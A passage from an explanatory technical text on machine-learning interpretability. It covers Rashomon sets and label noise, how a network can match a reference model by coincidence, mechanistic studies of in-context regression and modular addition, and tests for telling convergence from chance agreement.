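rows. With $\sigma=1$, that is 16 rows at a correlation of 0.5, 80 at 0.9 and 800 at 0.99. Doubling $\sigma$ multiplies these numbers by four, and for exact copies no number of rows is enough. Two features correlated at 0.99 might therefore cause no difficulty in a table of 10,000 loans but leave the choice between them almost open in a study of 100 patients.

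In binary classification, noise can also flip labels. If it flips a share $\rho$ of them at random, a model with error rate $e$ on the clean labels has an expected error rate of $e+\rho(1-2e)$ on the noisy ones. This shrinks the gap between any two models by a factor of $1-2\rho$. For example, flipping 20% of the labels changes error rates of 10% and 15% to 26% and 29%. If the Rashomon set includes every model within four percentage points of the best, the weaker model now enters it, although neither model has changed.

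A small test sample makes the remaining gap hard to detect. With 100 test cases, an error rate of 26% has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the three-point difference between these models. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.44 points.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) added noise to 12 real datasets by flipping up to 25% of the labels. They then listed all the small decision trees whose accuracy was close to the best. The number of such trees generally rose with noise, and on most datasets their predictions also became more varied.

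They also proved a limit on that variety. If the best model has error rate $L$ and the margin is $\theta$, then the average share of cases on which two good models differ is at most

$$2(L+\theta)(1-L-\theta)+2\theta.$$

With a margin of one percentage point, this is 13% when the best model is wrong 5% of the time and 45% when it is wrong 30% of the time. The average counts models with identical predictions only once. Good accuracy is therefore a much weaker guarantee that models' predictions agree when the data are noisy.

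Semenova and colleagues argue that noise also leads people to simpler models. Noisy labels make a model's performance on training data a worse guide to its performance on new data, and the researchers' bound on the gap between the two gets worse as the sample shrinks. Analysts notice the gap when they test models on held-out data, so they switch to a simpler class. In an experiment on four datasets, the trees selected this way were shallower when there was more noise. Simpler classes also had a higher Rashomon ratio, which is the fraction of models in the class that are nearly as good as the best.

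The fraction of models that are good can rise simply because a simpler class contains far fewer models, even if the number of good models does not increase. The number and variety of good models matter more for whether explanations agree, so the label-flipping experiment, which kept the class fixed, is more relevant. None of these experiments used neural networks. Semenova and colleagues also say that experiments support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets better than their theory does.

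Noise in the features can instead break the tie between the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate, equally noisy measurements of one quantity, the best linear model gives them equal weight, because averaging them cancels some of the noise.

### Should people just use the interpretable model?

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. Roughly, if good models fill a large part of the space of possible functions, at least one of them is probably simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, suggests that most real tabular datasets have large Rashomon sets, although it is easy to construct data with very small ones.

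But explanations can also differ more when the set of good models is large. On noisy data, a logistic regression has a good chance of matching a network's accuracy while relying on different features, much as the regression and the large network did on the freight data. Even in a large set, though, the good models may differ only in minor features. In the electrospinning study, for example, all 21 models ranked concentration first.

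Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of all three of these papers, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Data on crime, illness and lending are noisy, so an interpretable model can often predict about as well as a black box. Semenova and colleagues call the belief that black boxes are likely to be more accurate a "false premise". In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) restate her other argument, that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and may misdescribe how it reached its decision, while an interpretable model shows its own logic exactly. If a logistic regression predicts as well as a network, there is little reason to ask whether their explanations agree, because one can use the regression and read its reasons directly.

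The claim about accuracy needs checking on each dataset, because simple models do badly on some, as the linear surrogate did on the bike rentals. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found no stable ranking among the classification methods, so someone who tries only one interpretable model may miss a much better one. They did not test black-box networks, so their results don't show how often an interpretable model can replace a network.

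In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues object that interpretable models share a basic limitation with post-hoc explanations. The same weights can mean different things in different data. If two features are independent, the weights 1 and −1 combine two pieces of evidence, but in the sensor example they remove a heartbeat, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which they are doing.

This is a strong objection to treating coefficients as facts about a disease or a brain. It is weaker if the aim is to check what a deployed model computes, because the coefficients describe that exactly. Even then, a weight can be easy to misread. For example, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using sex to predict performance or removing the influence of sex from another feature.

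If, as Rudin assumes, many models are about equally good, several of them may be interpretable. The lasso and ridge models of the copied features are both easy to read, and their explanations differ. Choosing one of them makes clear how a decision was made, but another equally accurate interpretable model might have led to a different explanation or even a different decision for the same person.

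### Reporting only what all good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose to keep only the parts of an explanation that hold for every good model. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose how much error to tolerate. All models in the class with a loss below that limit count as good.
2. Check that every good model puts the prediction for this case on the same side of the average. If not, give no explanation for the case.
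3. Keep a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in every good model.
4. Rank one remaining feature above another only if its attribution is at least as large in every good model.

The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. A higher tolerance includes more models, so fewer statements hold for all of them, and the user has to balance caution against usefulness.

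The method searches the set of good models, called the Rashomon set, for the one that comes closest to contradicting a statement. If the statement holds for that model, it holds for all of them, so there is no need to list every good model, and there may be infinitely many. For linear and additive regression, the good models form an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and a formula gives the answer. The method also covers kernel ridge regression, a smooth nonlinear model, and random forests, for which it checks a large part of the Rashomon set. It does not cover neural networks.

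Laberge and colleagues illustrate the idea with five networks trained to similar accuracy on 1,000 cases. They generated the cases from a rule that treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ symmetrically, and gave these two features a correlation of 0.75. They explained a case in which both features had the same value, so the two should be equally important. Four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, and so did the average of all five. The fifth network, which did not, had the second-lowest error. The partial order does not rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ against each other, but it puts both above $x_3$, as all five networks did. It drops $x_4$, which had no effect in the true rule, because its sign differed between networks.

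In another example, the COMPAS system gave a risk score of 6 to a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a 3 to a 54-year-old white man with three. Laberge and colleagues fitted kernel ridge models to COMPAS scores to explain the difference. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. Among models with a loss up to 2% higher, the attribution for race could be positive or negative, while age always raised the score and was always the most important feature. The fitted models therefore could not establish whether race contributed to the difference. Nor does the result show that COMPAS ignores race, because the kernel models used seven features and only imitated a system that uses 137.

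When features are strongly correlated, this method can have very little to report. Laberge and colleagues removed one feature from every pair with a correlation above 0.55 before analysing house prices, because they expected such pairs to make the explanations less certain. If an ordinary linear regression included two exact copies of a feature, the weights (3, −2) and (−2, 3) would both count as good. Neither copy's weight would have a consistent sign, so the method would drop both, although their combined effect is certain. Treating the pair as one feature would avoid this.

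To compare a network with a reference model, a researcher could train several networks and several interpretable models of similar accuracy, then list the statements that hold for all of them. This would lack the guarantee of the exact method, because a network the researcher didn't train might still contradict any statement on the list. Each additional model can only shorten the list, so it is reasonable to stop adding networks once several in a row remove nothing.

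## When does a network match a reference model only by coincidence?

A network matches a reference model by coincidence when the two agree without computing their predictions in the same way. They give the same labels or similar attributions on the cases checked, but may disagree on others. For example, networks and interpretable models can all rank the same feature first and still arrive at their predictions differently.

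Two models converge, rather than match by coincidence, when the data leave only one good solution and both learn it. In Tan and colleagues' additive simulation, for example, the additive model and the large network both came close to the true rule, so they should also agree on new cases from the same source.

Even convergence doesn't show how a network computes its answer, because there can be many ways to compute the same function. SHAP and LIME depend only on a model's outputs, so they can't detect such differences, and claims about what happens inside a network need other evidence.

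### Why high agreement can mean little

A common cause of coincidental matches is that most test cases are easy, so different models give the same answers. Suppose two reference models, A and B, each choose between two labels and agree on 900 of 1,000 test cases. A network matches A on all 900 and on 50 of the other 100. It therefore agrees with A 95% of the time. Because there are only two labels, it matches B on the 50 cases where it doesn't match A, so it also agrees with B 95% of the time. Its agreement with A is not evidence that it works like A rather than B.

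Only the 100 contested cases can favour either model:

| Contested cases on which the network matches A | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 60 | 96% | 94% |
| 80 | 98% | 92% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |

In general, if A and B disagree on a share $d$ of the cases, and the network matches A on a fraction $p$ of those and both models on all the rest, then

$$\text{agreement with A}-\text{agreement with B}=d\,(2p-1).$$

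With $d=0.1$, the two agreement rates can't differ by more than ten percentage points. The network may match the 900 shared labels only because it is accurate, so the 100 cases where the reference models disagree are more informative. A network that chose at random on those cases would match A on 60 or more only about 3% of the time. The second row is therefore moderate evidence for A, although 96% and 94% look almost the same.

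A real example comes from Mahya and Fürnkranz, who compared two rule sets with a random forest on the Adult dataset. If both fidelity scores refer to the same cases, the two rule sets disagreed on at most about 10% of them. They made the same predictions on the remaining 90% or so, so those cases can't show which rule set matches the forest better.

A network can also match the reference model by relying on a correlated proxy. Suppose the reference model's label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive, and the network's label depends only on whether $x_2$ is positive. If both features are normally distributed with mean zero and a correlation of 0.95, the two models use different features but give the same label in 90% of cases. Without the correlation, they would agree in 50% of cases.

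Sometimes the agreement comes from the method of comparison rather than from any similarity between the models. Partial dependence can give identical explanations for a linear model and a network with a strong interaction between features. LIME tends to make different models look alike, and short lists of top features often overlap by chance.

### Transformers that solve regression problems

Tabular foundation models learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied in-context learning in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* by training transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contained up to 40 pairs of an input $x$ with eight features and an output $y=w\cdot x$. They drew new weights $w$ for every prompt, so the transformer had to predict each output from the earlier pairs alone.

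The reference models were standard ways to fit a linear model to those pairs. Ridge regression calculates

$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the outputs, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. Least squares is the case $\lambda=0$. Gradient descent instead starts from zero weights and improves them in small steps.

Akyürek and colleagues measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each reference model. They also fitted a linear model to the transformer's predictions on extra inputs and compared its weights with the reference model's, which is close to comparing explanations. On both measures, a 16-layer transformer was very close to least squares for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour methods, ridge regression and a single step of gradient descent matched the transformer less closely.

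Much of this match arises because different methods converge on the same weights. Eight noise-free examples are normally enough to determine all eight weights, so any method that fits the examples exactly will find the same ones. Least squares finds them directly, ridge regression comes very close if its penalty is tiny, and gradient descent reaches them after enough steps.

With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the usual form of least squares picks the smallest. The transformer's predictions matched this choice too. But gradient descent from zero also ends at the smallest weights that fit, so it remains a candidate if it runs for long enough. For example, suppose there are two features and the prompt contains only the pair $x=(1,2)$, $y=5$:

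| Reference | Weights | Prediction for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 0.83 |
| Gradient descent, one step of size 0.05 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent, ten such steps | (0.999, 1.998) | 0.999 |

All four reference models give the second feature twice the weight of the first, so the rank correlation between any two models' weights would be 1. The models differ only in the size of their predictions, and after ten steps, gradient descent's predictions are nearly the same size as those of least squares.

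When the data are noisy, the best ridge regression differs from least squares. If the true weights are normally distributed with variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the most accurate predictions. At every noise level Akyürek and colleagues tried, the transformer's behaviour was closest to ridge regression with this penalty.

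The training objective is enough to explain this close match. The transformer was trained to minimise squared error on prompts of this kind, and ridge regression with the ideal penalty minimises that error. Any network that did the task nearly perfectly would match ridge regression, however it computed its answers.

The closest reference model depended on the transformer's depth. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Even for this one task, it is therefore too general to conclude that transformers do least squares.

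Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the transformer's internal activations. $X^\top y$ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, the order in which a person would calculate them. As a control, they trained a transformer on prompts that all used the same weights, and the probes did worse on it. Probes can show that information is present, but not that the transformer uses it. Ridge regression, least squares and gradient descent all need $X^\top y$, so its presence isn't evidence for one over the others.

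### What later work found about the mechanism

At the time, the leading hypothesis was that each layer of the transformer performs one step of gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested this by comparing the layers instead of just the final output. They used a 12-layer transformer on linear regression problems with 20 features, and trained a separate output layer to get a prediction from each layer. For each method they compared, including gradient descent, they then looked for the number of steps that best matched each layer's predictions.

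Their main alternative was the iterative Newton method, which builds up the inverse of $S=X^\top X$ by repeating

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k.$$

You can't distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent by the final output. Along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $s$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ leaves a fraction $(1-\eta s)^n$ of the error after $n$ steps. Each Newton step squares the remaining fraction, so if the method starts from $M_0=\eta I$ (not quite the start that Fu and colleagues used), it leaves $(1-\eta s)^{2^k}$ after $k$ steps. Its predictions after $k$ steps are then exactly those of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps, so ten Newton steps match 1,024 gradient descent steps.

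The network's rate of progress was closer to that of Newton's method than to that of gradient descent. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially. The last few layers matched the least-squares solution, which both methods eventually reach.

Fu and colleagues then used inputs that varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent is slow on such data because a step small enough for the high-variance directions barely changes the weights in the others. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, but the 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps.

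This is good evidence against one ordinary gradient step per layer, but it doesn't establish that the transformer runs Newton's method. Another fast method, BFGS, matched the layers similarly, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this faster type. They also cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached the same speed by approximating the inverse indirectly.

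The same experiments include a clear coincidental match. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input in sequence, had about the same average error as five steps of Newton's method. But when Fu and colleagues tested it on examples from earlier in the prompt, it did better on recent examples than on older ones, whereas five Newton steps do equally well on both. The LSTM was more like a method that updates its weights after each new example and gradually loses the effect of earlier ones.

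The mechanism also depends on the architecture. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) reports results similar to Fu's for a simplified transformer with linear attention. When the data varied much more in some directions than in others, the trained models consistently found methods faster than gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that if a linear transformer's weight matrices have a certain sparse form, it performs exactly gradient descent with rescaled directions.

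Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, found something else again in a very small transformer. With one feature, least squares has a simple formula,

$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x),$$

where $u$ is the new input, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, $C$ is the covariance of $x$ and $y$, and $V$ is the variance of $x$. Attention can multiply and add but not divide. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, however, which divides a list of numbers by its own spread. If $V$ is by far the largest entry in the list, this amounts to dividing the others by $V$, up to a constant.

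Hagiwara first built a two-layer transformer of this kind by hand, then trained one with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The trained transformer mainly used the formula instead of gradient steps, although other mechanisms remained. It was trained to output the least-squares prediction, so its outputs were bound to match if training succeeded, and only the internal evidence is informative. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) extends the construction to masked attention, which hides part of the prompt from each position.

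### Two ways to add on a clock

In regression, the candidate methods at least give different predictions if they stop early. Modular addition is a harder case because networks can answer every question correctly and still differ internally. The task is to add whole numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12.

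Some of the networks place each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. An earlier study had found that such a network adds the two angles and reads off the result, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, which attention can supply. They found that a network with its attention held constant uses another method, which they call Pizza:

1. Take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre.
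2. Use absolute values to work out which line the midpoint is on, and read off the sum.

If $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ the scores

$$\text{Clock}=\cos(\omega(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{Pizza}=\bigl|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)\bigr|\,\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

Both scores are highest at the correct answer, so the predictions are the same. But the Pizza score also depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, because the midpoint of two distant numbers is close to the centre. The table shows the score of the correct answer on a 12-hour clock:

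| Sum | Answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 7 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint for 2 + 8 is the centre of the circle, as it is for 1 + 7, so the two sums can't be distinguished using a single Pizza circle. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas have a correlation of 0.90 over all inputs and possible answers, so a network that used one would also resemble the other. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a decent fit.

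They also checked whether the output responds similarly to both inputs. The responses should match in Pizza, which uses only the midpoint, but generally not in Clock. The two responses were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the standard one. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, the trained networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

Many networks matched neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy placed the numbers on circles, and between 6% and 12% of deeper networks did.

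Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division into Clock and Pizza. They examined the same two published networks, but grouped all the units that respond to the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in such a group before its nonlinear step, and the points filled a disc, as Pizza predicts, instead of lying on the edge of a circle, as Clock predicts. They conclude that both architectures use the same algorithm and that Clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks as versions of one method, an approximation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

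If they are right, the standard network's match with Clock was itself coincidental. The network failed the tests for Pizza and behaved roughly as Clock should, but ruling out Pizza supports Clock only if there is no third candidate. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured still exist, so the dispute is partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description.

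### Simplified networks that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network to interpret it, for instance by keeping only the main directions in which its internal activations vary. Like a separately trained reference model, the simplified network can match the original on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, even though one would expect it to be more reliable because it consists of the original's own parts.

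In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets to predict each closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. Training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention and compared the simplified network with the original on familiar bracket patterns, new patterns and deeper nesting.

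A simplified network that kept only four dimensions of the attention data made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the original network had learned.

Another simplification led to the opposite error. The second layer puts most of its attention on one earlier bracket, so Friedman and colleagues made it put all its attention there. This version closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version was slightly more accurate. The simplified version was closer to the algorithm a person would write for this task than to what the network did.

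Similar gaps appeared in larger models that were trained on Java to predict the next character of code, then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for predictions that follow a strict rule and smaller where many nearby clues help.

Part of the reason may be that the largest variations in a network's activations do not always reflect everything the network uses. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes one easy and one hard feature of its input. With only two dimensions of its activations kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

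### How many explanations can fit one network?

New inputs can reveal flaws in a simplified network, but sometimes there are no new inputs to try. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Apart from a little added noise, there are only four possible inputs, and every correct account of XOR gives the same four answers, so any evidence for one account over another must come from inside the network.

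They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each and searched it exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85. For each circuit, they then searched exhaustively for ways to interpret its units as logical operations, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

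The second search started from an algorithm. XOR can be computed by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first. For each algorithm, Méloux and colleagues looked for units that could be carrying out its intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by replacing those units' activations with the ones from another input and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 ways of assigning the steps to units that passed perfectly, with some for each algorithm.

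This test is stricter than any comparison of attributions, but it still didn't single out one algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one.

The totals overstate the problem in one respect, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Only 56 formulas for XOR exist of the kind that Méloux and colleagues considered. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions, probably because they had less spare capacity. A network trained on a rich task may therefore be less ambiguous than the XOR network. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

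Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough for practical purposes if it correctly predicts what the network will do, including after someone changes the network's parts, even if other explanations work too. People who want the one true explanation need stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments.

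### Language models as explainers

When a language model explains a network, its explanation could also be right by coincidence. The language model has learned a lot about what predictive models usually show, so it could describe a typical medical model and be mostly right about the network it was asked to explain. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) used networks designed to expose this.

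Liu and Yang simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. Besides ten clinical features, the data contained ten made-up laboratory values. In some datasets, the risk of death depended either on whether one of these values exceeded a threshold or on whether two were high together. In others, the laboratory values had no effect. Because the values had no medical meaning, a language model could not use medical knowledge to tell these datasets apart. Liu and Yang then asked GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions.

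| Condition | Network size | Planted relationship recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 353 weights | 12 of 12 runs |
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 3,457 weights | 4 of 6 runs |
| Able to run calculations | 353 to 38,401 weights | 39 of 39 runs |

The first two rows use the study's default instruction. With calculations, Astra also never reported a planted relationship in 21 runs on networks that had none. It did equally well when it could query the network's predictions but had no access to the weights.

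Astra therefore described the network it was given, not a typical one. Results from an earlier set of smaller networks also support this. One of those networks had learned a dip in risk between the ages of 50 and 60, which a doctor would not expect. Astra recovered the planted relationships in this set in all six runs without tools. Liu and Yang also rearranged the units of two such networks and reversed the signs of half the units, which changes the weights but not the function. Astra's explanations stayed nearly the same.

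The prompts may have contributed to this result. The printed example tells Astra to explain what this network computes, not what such a model would usually show. It also warns that Astra's formula will be checked against the network's predictions. The study doesn't show what Astra would do without that warning.

When Astra failed on larger networks without tools, it was because it had calculated the gradient at one average patient and extended it in a straight line to everyone else, not because it had relied on medical knowledge. The gradient was correct, but the resulting formula described the whole network poorly and included effects that didn't exist.

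A faithful description of a network can still mislead readers about the data. In networks with no planted relationship, Astra listed three to eight unexpected effects per run. These were real but small irregularities in the networks, and Astra reported their sizes correctly. A reader who ignored the sizes could mistake the effects for medical findings.

Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra could find a group of patients whose risk a network underestimated because of faulty death records. A network can underestimate risk only relative to some reference, so in one version they specified an additive reference model. In that version, every run without tools that gave an answer also raised a false alarm on a network trained on correct records. The false alarms were all in a region where that network was not additive, so a difference from the reference model was not evidence of a fault.

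### Tests and their limits

The easiest test is to score the network only on inputs where reference models A and B disagree. About 100 such inputs are enough to distinguish a network that matches A 60% of the time from one that chooses at random, and about 400 are enough if it matches A 55% of the time. This test can rule out A or B as a full description of the network's behaviour, but not a third model that nobody has proposed and that happens to agree with A on those inputs.

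If the test data contain too few contested cases, a researcher can generate more. But a generated case, such as an 80-year-old with five years of work experience and a newborn child, may be unlike anything in the training data. A network's output for such a case may depend mostly on its random starting weights, so a mismatch there is weaker evidence than a mismatch on a real case.

Changing one feature at a time can reveal that a network relies on a proxy. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, a researcher could change $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed. The reference model's label would change and the network's would not, although the two agree on 90% of real cases. But this test creates unusual inputs, and it misses a feature's role when another feature can substitute for it.

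Interventions on a network's internal parts test how it calculates its output. If swapping a unit's activation does not have the effect that an algorithm predicts, the unit does not play the role assigned to it. Passing is weaker evidence, since two incompatible algorithms passed every such test in the XOR network. It helps to state in advance which other algorithms would fail.

Retraining both models on collected or simulated data in which the two features vary independently can help show whether their correlation caused the agreement. If agreement falls, the correlation was probably supporting it. If agreement stays high, the new data may simply have forced both models to use the right feature. Retraining also produces a different network, so the result concerns what the architecture tends to learn, not what the original network does. Testing the original network on the decorrelated data,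 without retraining, shows its behavior more directly.

Training with several seeds can show that a match was luck, if it appears in only some runs. A match in every run is harder to interpret, because all the runs could share the same proxy or side effect of training. For example, Liu and Yang examined networks trained on three random resamples of one set of patients. All three contained an interaction between the same two laboratory values, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85, that was absent from the rule behind the data. Resamples of one dataset also share its chance patterns, so newly collected data would make a better test.

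The last test is a **random-model baseline**, which calculates the same agreement score for a network that can't have learned the relevant reasoning because it is untrained or its training labels were shuffled. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) applied this test to the claim that language models learn from their prompts by something like gradient descent. Part of the evidence for that claim was that examples in a prompt change a model's internal activations in much the same way as training on those examples does. On one measure of this similarity, untrained models scored slightly higher than the trained model did with ordinary gradient descent, even though their similarity could not have come from learning.

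A score well above this baseline shows that the agreement depends on training, but not that the network learned the reference model's reasoning, because a network that had learned to use a good proxy would also beat the baseline.
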